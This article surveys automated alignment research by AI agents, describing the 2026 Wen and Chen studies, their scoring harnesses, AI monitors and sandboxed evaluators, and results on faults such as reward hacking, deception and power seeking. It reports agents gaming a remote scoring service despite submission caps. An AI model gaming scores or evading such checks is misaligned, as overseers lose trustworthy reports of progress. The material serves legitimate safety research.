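# Testing many alignment methods in parallel with automated research: promises and methodological risks

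## What is being automated, and why anyone wants to test so many methods

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Much of the daily work is experimental. A researcher might notice that a language model lies under pressure or helps with a request it should refuse. The researcher then thinks of a way to train the fault out, trains the model, and measures whether the fault has shrunk. In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results, began to carry out these steps without a person at each one. An agent that does this is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), and a small team of them can try hundreds of ideas in a couple of days.

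An alignment method is a procedure for training or supervising a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. A variant is a version of a method with its own objective, data and settings, specific enough to train and score. The target model is the model being trained, not the agent doing the research.

### One method, written out

Sycophancy, in this field, means giving in to a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. A small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switch to Sydney when the user objects. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AARs work on this fault in Qwen3.5-2B. This is an open model with about two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. One of the methods in the paper works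 as follows.

A program takes questions from a public collection and has the target model answer each one. It then appends a stock objection from a user who thinks otherwise. The same model writes two continuations, one under instructions that make it stand by its answer and one under instructions that make it concede. Each training example is therefore a triple: the conversation so far, $x$, the reply that holds firm, $y_w$, and the reply that caves, $y_l$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity, the loss of a standard technique called direct preference optimisation:

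$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting, here 0.1. At the start the two copies agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the firm reply about 150 times as likely as before and the caving reply about 1/150 as likely. Each logarithm then has size about 5, the bracket comes to 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

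Almost every part of that recipe could be changed. The objective could drop the comparison and have the model imitate firm replies (supervised fine-tuning), or it could move the model's word-by-word probabilities under pressure towards those it gives without pressure (self-distillation). The data could include only questions that the model first answered correctly, which seems important because a model that learns to defend wrong answers becomes more stubborn but no more honest. The data could also include cases where the user is right. $\beta$, the size of each training step and the number of passes through the data can vary too. Four objectives, five ways of building the data, three step sizes and three training lengths already make 180 variants.

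Some of these choices seem to matter much more than others. Chen and colleagues measure progress as headroom closed, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has covered 0.15 of the available 0.60, or 25%. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, the best sycophancy variant closed 6.0% of the headroom with public data only and 4.5% when the agents could build any data. When they could also use self-distillation, the best result rose to 18.7%, and with no restriction on the objective or the data it reached 26.4%. These results suggest that the objective is the choice to vary, but the evidence is promising but tentative. Each condition ran only once, and in a companion experiment on the same model, repeats of a single condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions, some of which were six to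 nine points.

### Where a score comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Those in the Chen study average about 200 items each. A program can check items that have one right answer, and a judge model, which is another language model working from a written rubric, grades free-text replies. The study also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and converses with the target model. The judge model scored each of these conversations from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

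Researchers divide data by what they use it for. Training data changes the model, and the typical sycophancy variant used fewer than 500 training examples. Researchers use validation data to choose among models that have already finished training, and test data to measure the final result after that choice. With 1,000 questions, one might train on 600, choose on 200 and report on the last 200. Chen and colleagues took the variants that led on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, chose among them with a benchmark the agents never saw, and kept Petri as the test. Data can change roles without anyone intending it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring without limit, and they concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

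Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices. The same variant scores somewhat differently with a different seed, so Chen and colleagues trained each idea from a human researcher on three seeds. Doing the same for the 180 variants above would take 540 training runs.

The choice of test items also adds chance to a score, because a different 200 questions would have given a different result. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If a model holds firm on 120 of 200 items, its score is 60% and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. If a second model holds firm on 140 of another 200 items,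 the gap is ten points and the p-value is about 0.04, meaning that two equally firm models would show a gap at least that wide about four times in a hundred.

### The case for trying hundreds

Wen and colleagues say that they have far more promising directions than researchers, so an hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer and riskier ones, which need human judgement more. They report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, which gives a sense of the human pace.

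The experiments are quick, at least on small models. Chen and colleagues allowed each variant about 30 minutes of training on one data-centre chip. Not counting scoring time, one chip can train 48 variants a day, and 21 chips can train about a thousand. Training runs in the Wen study took under two hours. Agents also cost less than researchers. Chen and colleagues put an AAR at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human participants, though the $4 covers only the use of the language model. Wen and colleagues estimate about $22 an hour, including computing. Unlike a researcher, an agent can also run in many copies at once. Wen and colleagues write that, in principle, thousands of AARs could compress months of human research into hours.

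Testing hundreds of variants is justified only if experts can't tell beforehand which few are worth trying, and apparently they often can't. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and they wonder whether research taste, the ability to pick good problems and approaches, is worth more than diversity alone.

Another argument for automating alignment research is urgency. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a world in which fast AI labour builds increasingly capable systems while making them safe still depends on slow, scarce human labour. In that world, humans run out of time unless the safety work turns out to be small or developers hold back. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the April experiment, opens with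 the same worry about whether alignment can keep up.

Experiments are cheap only when the fault appears quickly in a small model. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, in which case observing them would take many long runs. Results can also change with model size. In the Wen study, approaches based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on small models, though the researchers think these approaches might work on larger ones.

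### How the idea developed

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed automating alignment research in March 2022, before the means to do it existed. In his personal newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he described a minimal viable product for alignment, which he defined as an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Automation would turn computing power into alignment progress. He also wondered what the best of 100 machine-written alignment ideas would look like, or the best of a million.

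The best of a million ideas is useful only if someone can recognise it. Leike's answer was that evaluating an idea is often easier than producing one. An early commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work in the field, objected that the plan would optimise for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer. A strategy can look promising without being sound, and a harder search creates more chances for such a strategy to turn up.

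OpenAI adopted the plan anyway. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, repeats the premise that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, and expects human researchers to spend more and more of their effort on review. It also acknowledges that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then to building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" over four years. The summary of a podcast interview from that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), describes the plan as first building a trustworthy AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

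After moving to Anthropic, Leike described in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) how the company's model Claude had taken over research chores one at a time during 2025. By then, Claude wrote almost all the research code, ran standard training and evaluation jobs mostly by itself, and did most of the reading of transcripts. Wen and colleagues in April, and Chen and colleagues in August, built systems that combined such chores into a complete search.

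### What a score can settle

Both studies deliberately chose problems with results that can be scored. Wen and colleagues worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They stress that this task, unlike most current alignment research, is "outcome-gradable", meaning that a method's performance can be measured on held-out data. Comparing sycophancy variants on a fixed benchmark is also outcome-gradable. People can disagree about whether the benchmark is good, but once they agree to use it, they can score the variants without further debate.

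Other parts of alignment research have no such number. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem, since people easily recognise pictures of buses even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture one of a bus. Carlsmith draws a similar line, and is more hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check than about conceptual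 work, where the main check is that people think about it.

The sycophancy example contains both kinds of task. A program can establish that a variant holds firm on 140 out of 200 items. A person has to judge the part that matters to the user, which is whether those items represent the ways real users pressure a model, and whether the model will still correct someone who is mistaken about a medicine and upset about it.

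Researchers disagree about how much of the field is measurable. Leike thinks much of it is, or can be made so with effort. In *Alignment is not solved* he lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable, and suggests that elsewhere they could write a rubric, optimise against it and keep refining it until it is hard to cheat. If the models lack taste, he would let them try many things, then filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones. He also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that measurable and fuzzy tasks separate cleanly. Even an agent with the seemingly clear-cut task of searching a model for faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and larger judgements about safety depend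 on those decisions.

Chen and colleagues seem to have moved a little towards the second view. They first wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), they say only that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide this, and they dropped the word "reliably" from the title. The narrower claim is easier to defend because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

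Automated search holds the most promise where a score is enough to judge a method, but the worry is greatest where someone has to interpret that score. A search at this scale involves both. Agents can train, score and rank a thousand variants, but a person still has to decide whether to believe the ranking and what it shows about the top variant.

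## How an automated search over alignment methods works

The August 2026 system produces its ranking through a loop. Five agents work on the same fault in parallel, and each one proposes a variant, trains it, gets a score and uses that score to decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues ran this loop separately on ten faults, including sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests whose disguise gets past the model's refusals) and hallucination (here, making claims that a source document does not support). The agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each run lasts up to 48 hours and ends sooner if the scores stop improving.

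### Setting up a run

People choose the benchmarks, three to five for each fault. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 items and 25 model replies from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were correct and that the items drew out the fault. The untrained model also had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on each benchmark. A model above that range has little left to fix, and one below it may lack a basic ability that alignment training can't supply. Of the small open models that met these conditions, the researchers used the one with the most room to improve. This is a sensible way to test whether agents can fix a fault, but the gains may be smaller on models that start out better behaved.

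Four "librarian" agents then survey earlier research. One covers safety training in general, one the particular fault, one the causes of the fault and the ways to measure it, and one recent work in neighbouring areas. Each entry in their survey gives a method's objective, its settings and the conditions under which it should help. The research agents can add entries during the run. One agent working on sycophancy added a form of self-distillation in which a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher, so that the model in training loses less of its existing ability.

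Each research agent also receives a briefing that defines the fault, lists the scored benchmarks with the model's current score on each, and sets out the rules. The hallucination briefing, for example, lists the untrained model's score on one benchmark as 0.577 and includes a one-line hint to answer only from the passage. The agents know the names of the scored benchmarks but never see the test items. They also know that a held-out benchmark exists, but not which one it is. Chen and colleagues name the scored benchmarks because human researchers also know which benchmarks they are trying to improve. However, the benchmarks are public and the agents can search the web, so an agent can find out what the items look like even though it may not train on them.

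### One iteration

At the start of each iteration, the agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. It then writes a short paper about its choice before training anything. For example, one sycophancy method trains a model on pairs of firm and caving replies. In the paper for that method, the agent argues that a model trained only to imitate firm replies never learns to make the caving reply less likely, so it caves again on new questions. The agent also describes the loss, the source of the questions, the training settings and at least five related works, and declares that the method uses no benchmark data.

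An agent writes its paper before its method is scored, so the paper contains no results. The harness, the software around the agents, freezes the text under a permanent identifier and later posts it unchanged next to the score. An agent therefore can't see a good score and then invent a reason for it. Freezing the text does much less to address repeated attempts, because an agent can write another paper for a nearly identical variant an hour later, and the top of the leaderboard will show whichever scored best. The team running the search also keeps the record itself, rather than registering it with an outside body.

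Two AI monitors then check the proposal. One reads the code and rejects the proposal if the training data comes from the agent or a larger model, or if it includes benchmark data in any form. Without the rule about where the data comes from, an agent could write good answers for the small model to copy, and the score would mostly reflect how well the agent behaves. The other monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the proposal if the two differ materially, or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the run. Approval covers only that exact code, so an agent that edits a line has to apply again.

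The agent then trains the model with any technique that fits into the half hour on one chip, but reinforcement learning rarely does. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56% of the variants and preference optimisation in 28%, so the search mostly covers methods that work quickly.

A separate evaluator scores the trained model. It runs under its own user account, and the operating system stops the agent from reading the held-out data there. The agent receives an overall score, a score for each scored benchmark, and a pass or fail result from a gate on general capability. The gate uses 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. It disqualifies a variant if the 95% interval on any of the three lies entirely below the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues estimate that a drop must exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to disqualify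 a variant, so smaller losses pass the gate.

The harness posts the score, the paper and the code to a forum that all five agents can read, and the leaderboard ranks the variant against the others. The agent's session then ends, and the agent starts the next iteration without the earlier conversation, keeping only a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) gives some reason to think that a fresh start helps. In its experiments, parallel agents progressed more slowly as their sessions grew, even when they could communicate. On one task, a team that cleared its sessions from time to time finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs.

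### How the score works

For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculates the headroom closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

If any benchmark stays at its baseline or falls below it, the overall score is zero.

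Suppose a variant raises one benchmark from 0.50 to 0.80, raises another from 0.40 to 0.64 and leaves a third at 0.70. The fractions are 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, 0.24/0.60 = 0.40 and 0. Their geometric mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.33. If the agent then revises the variant and the third benchmark rises to 0.73, its fraction becomes 0.03/0.30 = 0.10, and the overall score rises to the cube root of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.10, or about 0.29.

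From there, the agent gains most by working on the weakest benchmark. Three more points on the third benchmark would raise the overall score to about 0.36, while five more on the first would raise it only to 0.30. The best sycophancy variant shows the same effect. It closed 67.7% of the headroom on a feedback benchmark and 33.3% on ELEPHANT, but its overall score was only about 26%, so it must have closed far less on the remaining benchmark.

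The geometric mean makes it hard to score well by fixing one easy benchmark, but it also makes the overall score sensitive to small changes near the baseline. With 200 items and a true score of 0.70, the standard error is about three points, so the rise from 0.70 to 0.73 in the example could be chance. It would still raise the variant's overall score from 0 to 0.29. An agent would mistake this for a breakthrough if it looked only at the overall score and not at the separate benchmark scores, where the change is small.

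### The looser design of April

Wen and colleagues gave their agents far more freedom. Nine copies of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. Their task was to train a strong model with only a weak model's supervision, mostly on choosing the better of two chat replies. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

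$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Here "student" is the strong model's score after training with the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is its score after training with the true labels. The formula has the same form as headroom closed, but its ceiling is a score that training has reached rather than a perfect score.

The agents had no access to the true labels. They sent their predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues knew that unlimited submissions made cheating worse, but found that a cap helped only if it was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The August harness prevents one form of cheating by having agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, so they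 can't change individual answers and see how the score changes.

The April harness also prescribed no workflow. During development, Wen and colleagues had tried a fixed sequence in which each agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a small test, trained in full and analysed the result. The agents did worse with this sequence because it led to full experiments even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents without a sequence first checked the assumption with a test that took little compute. The researchers did not confirm these findings at full scale.

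One reason to let a language model choose the next experiment is that it can use information other than the scores of past experiments. A simpler program could keep the highest-scoring ideas, alter them slightly and test the results, but if training failed because the steps were too large, it might discard a good idea for its low score. A language model agent could read the training log, reduce the step size and try again.

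The August harness moves back towards a fixed sequence, since every variant needs a paper and approval before training. This makes the work easier to check. It may also slow the search, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a looser arrangement.

### Speed and cost

The August agents proposed 1,601 variants across the ten faults, which the paper calls methods. The charts in the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues show between 44 variants for reward hacking and 221 for sycophancy. These counts add up to 1,660, so the two totals apparently include slightly different things. For each fault, five agents worked for 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours, and proposed about 160 variants, which works out to at most an hour and a half per variant. Training took about half an hour of that, and scoring could take up to another half hour. Training every proposed variant would have taken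 about 800 chip-hours across the whole study.

The April agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour. Anthropic describes that total as including the cost of training models, whereas the August figure of $4 an hour covers only the use of the language model. This difference probably explains most of the gap. 
An August agent may also use the language model little while it waits for training and scoring to finish, which would lower its hourly cost further.

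The $4 figure is the fairer comparison with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers, because neither includes chips. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200 in pay, while a variant that takes an agent an hour and a half costs about $6. At this rate, ten full runs of 240 agent-hours each would cost at most $9,600. These sums exclude the time people spent building the harness and checking the benchmarks by hand. That cost is fixed, so it matters less as a team tries more variants.

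### Whether parallel agents explore different ideas

Five agents are a poor substitute for five researchers if they all try the same thing. Both studies measured this by sorting variants into families, such as self-distillation or preference optimisation, and calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of variants in family $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. If eight variants all belong to one family, the entropy is 0. If four use self-distillation and four use preference optimisation, it is 1 bit. A split of four, two and two across three families gives 1.5 bits, and one variant in each of eight families gives 3 bits, the maximum for eight families.

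In April, Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents that all started from the same prompt with a team whose agents each got a different direction. The directions were short and vague. Clark (2026) quotes one in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 454*: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without using labels. The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Those with directions kept trying a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR.

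This apparently strong evidence for distinct starting points comes from only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team also read each other's findings, so they aren't nine independent trials. A lucky discovery by one agent could have improved the whole team's results.

Chen and colleagues tested starting points with more repetition and found no benefit. They worked on jailbreaks and ran three kinds of team seven times each. One kind started with no human idea, one gave all five agents the same human idea, and one gave each agent a different human idea. The researchers measured how widely each team searched by calculating entropy over 11 consecutive variants at a time. Different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but that lead disappeared within about 20 variants. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.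 Ten variants in one family and one in another give 0.44 bits, so by then almost all the variants came from a single family. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

The two results may not conflict. The April agents got vague directions, while the August agents got complete proposals from human researchers and were told to implement them faithfully, improve on them and drop them if something else clearly worked better. During development, Wen and colleagues had already found that agents made much less progress with detailed ideas written in advance by Claude than with vague directions. The tasks differed too, and the August agents all read the same literature survey, which may have drawn them towards the same methods. Giving vague directions to agents in the August harness would help separate these explanations.

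It is also unclear how much convergence matters. Across the ten August runs, entropy stayed near half of its maximum and drifted down slightly while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth did not track performance. On sycophancy, 98% of the variants trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Convergence is reasonable if agents settle on a family of methods because it works, and on two faults, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once that scored better. On average, though, a run reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter, before some of the searches had narrowed. The early variety may have produced those gains, but the first improvements in a search are usually the easiest, so we can't tell from the timing alone.

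Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original by having an AI judge block every proposal it did not find surprising enough. They did this in one extra run on sycophancy and one on power seeking. Compared with the ordinary runs, benchmark scores were higher on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the variant with the judge behaved much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These runs show that the agents can abandon their usual methods without lowering their benchmark scores, but one run per fault is little evidence about whether they should do so.

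Other studies suggest that current agents often converge on similar ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that the methods agents proposed for a given task were mostly small variations on one approach under different names. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from AI systems had 7.5% less breadth than human papers in the same research areas, a modest gap. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) attributes some of the convergence to the set-up, because ten parallel agents with identical prompts concentrated on fewer ideas.

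Giving each agent a lasting role may work better than giving each a different starting idea. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had four agents write fast code for graphics chips. Sharing results alone gave mixed outcomes, but when each agent also kept a specialised role, the group produced the fastest code in all seven comparisons. Code speed is easier to measure than honesty, so the finding may not carry over to alignment methods.

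### Which parts of the harness matter

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the August harness and repeated the sycophancy search to see what each part contributes. They compared the best score among the first 150 scored variants, so the complete harness scores 23.3% here rather than the 26.4% it reached by the end of its run.

| Shared forum | Literature review | Internet access | Best headroom closed |
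|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes, prepared beforehand | No | 29.4% |

Without the forum, the agents could not see each other's results, and the best score fell by about six points. A fair test of the literature review compares the two searches without internet access, where having a review added nearly nine points. Removing internet access did no visible harm as long as the agents had a review.

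Each row is a single run, and repeats of one condition varied by more than these gaps. Taken at face value, the last row means that removing internet access improved the search by six points, about as much as removing the forum hurt it. Few people would conclude from this evidence that internet access hurts the search, and this experiment provides no stronger evidence that the forum helps.

Other studies provide better evidence for the forum. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten agents sharing a forum beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. Teams did worse when the forum was replaced with a manager agent that assigned the work. *AIRA_2* (2026) found that parallel agents that shared nothing levelled off early, at the same final performance as an agent working with a single chip. How agents share findings also seems to matter. When Wen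 and colleagues put findings in a database, their agents searched by keyword and found only what they already knew to look for. Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better because the agents could browse and come across results they would not have searched for.

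## What the searches have found so far

### Training a strong model from a weak teacher

In April 2026, nine AI agents came close to solving a problem on which two researchers had made little progress by hand. The problem is a small version of supervising AI systems more capable than people, which people may eventually have to do but nobody can test yet. Wen and colleagues had a weak language model supervise a stronger one by labelling its training data, sometimes incorrectly.

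The weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The training examples came from two public collections of rated replies. The researchers tested the student on other examples from those collections and on two collections not used in its training.

The researchers' best PGR after seven days was 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. If, for example, the teacher picked the better reply 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels did so 80% of the time, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

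That gap is too large to be explained by luck, but the agents had advantages. They could invent their own methods, while the researchers tuned methods from earlier papers. They also worked for 800 hours, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days for a week. The agents had unlimited submissions too, so some of the 0.97 may reflect a fit to that particular test set.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the agents had reached their scores by piling one trick on another. They had Claude rate the complexity of each method and also counted lines of code. Complexity rose with the score early on, but later the score kept rising while complexity barely changed.

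### A discovered method, step by step

The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78, and the researchers later tried it on a production model. EM Posterior estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be right, corrects the labels, and trains the student on the corrected ones.

The program first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better reply, A or B. It uses several wordings and puts the replies in both orders, so three wordings give six answers. For each answer it records the margin, $\log p(A) - \log p(B)$, which is positive if the model gives A the higher probability. The average margin measures the model's initial preference, and the spread shows how much that preference depends on the wording.

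Next, for each kind of example, the program estimates how often the teacher chooses A when A is better and how often it chooses A when B is better. It bases these estimates on the teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread, and whether the two models agree. The program has no correct labels to learn from, so it looks for the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

It then combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. If $w$ is the teacher's label, the probability that A is better is

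$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(w \mid A)\,P(A) + P(w \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

where $P(A)$ comes from the strong model's margins. Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance and the teacher chooses A. If the teacher chooses A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%. The corrected label therefore leans towards B, against the teacher. If those rates were 90% and 10%, the result would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and the teacher's label would stand.

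The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so the program uses them to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, recalculates the labels, and repeats the cycle once more.

The techniques are all familiar in statistics, and Wen and colleagues report that they could understand and check the agents' methods much faster than they could have come up with them. But the method works only if the strong model's predictions are already informative before training. If the margins are close to zero, the program can't use them to correct the teacher.

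### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting settings but not adding or removing parts. The best idea from the chat task worked on both. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Most of the hand-tuned methods scored around 0.2, so 0.47 is still a gain, but it is only about half of what the idea achieved on chat. The other idea worked on mathematics and failed on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could predict without training, and the strong model was much weaker on code.

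The researchers then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using a set of chat preferences and Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out evaluations, which is within the noise. EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, was not the winning method, although The Decoder reported that the winning method had failed in production.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's preferences between two replies, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

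Both explanations are plausible, and one attempt with one method can't show which is right. Still, the April experiment provides no evidence that a method found on a four-billion-parameter model helps a production model. The researchers also warn that agents searching directly on a large model might find better methods for it.

### Ten faults in small models

The August experiment was much broader. Chen and colleagues ran ten searches, and the best variant in each closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. They then repeated each selected method on a larger model.

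| Fault | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
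| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

Each fault has its own benchmarks, and the researchers used five different target models, so comparing the figures doesn't show which faults are easiest to fix. Each figure is also the best of many noisy scores, so it probably overstates the variant's true quality.

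On the held-out benchmarks, which are better evidence, the top variant did better than the untrained model for all ten faults. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the held-out benchmark differs from those used in the search. For prompt injection, the agents optimised against text-based attacks, and the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses tools. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents were already optimising against, so a gain there is weaker evidence of general improvement. Using several benchmarks in the search also seems to matter, because searches that optimised only one mostly produced gains that did not carry over.

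The gains also held on larger models. The researchers retrained each larger model with the selected method and copied nothing from the small one, so this tests whether the method works at another size. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. In longer searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents also reduced ten faults at once.

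In the Petri audits, the selected method did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied widely, even between faults with similar benchmark results. On the benchmarks, the method had closed 79% of the headroom for prompt injection and 82% for deception. In the audits, where 10 is the worst score, prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which means the model had mostly stopped misbehaving. Deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which means the model still misbehaved badly.

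### What the training cost in ability

Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the methods preserved general capability, and added "largely" in the revised version. The qualifier was needed because the selected methods maintained or improved general knowledge on eight of the ten faults but reduced the ability to follow precise instructions on all ten. That ability fell by 9.5 to 12 points on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

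None of these drops is large enough by itself to rule out chance, so the variants passed the gate. But all ten scores fell, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if each were equally likely to rise or fall. The ten results aren't fully independent, since several faults share a target model and therefore a starting score, but some loss of ability still seems much more likely than none.

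The agent that wrote the winning deception method anticipated this problem but did not solve it. The method collects the target model's own answers to neutral questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when a user offers a tip for a lie or asks it to continue a passage containing a false claim. A model trained only on such cases might learn to contradict or ignore anything added to a question. The agent therefore included pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the planted claim is true, so that the model learns to correct the false claim and accept the true one. It also added examples of following harmless formatting instructions, but instruction-following still fell by at least 9.5 points.

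### Comparing the agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own.

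The best agent variant beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours). At the average pace of the searches, a team would have proposed about 20 variants by then.

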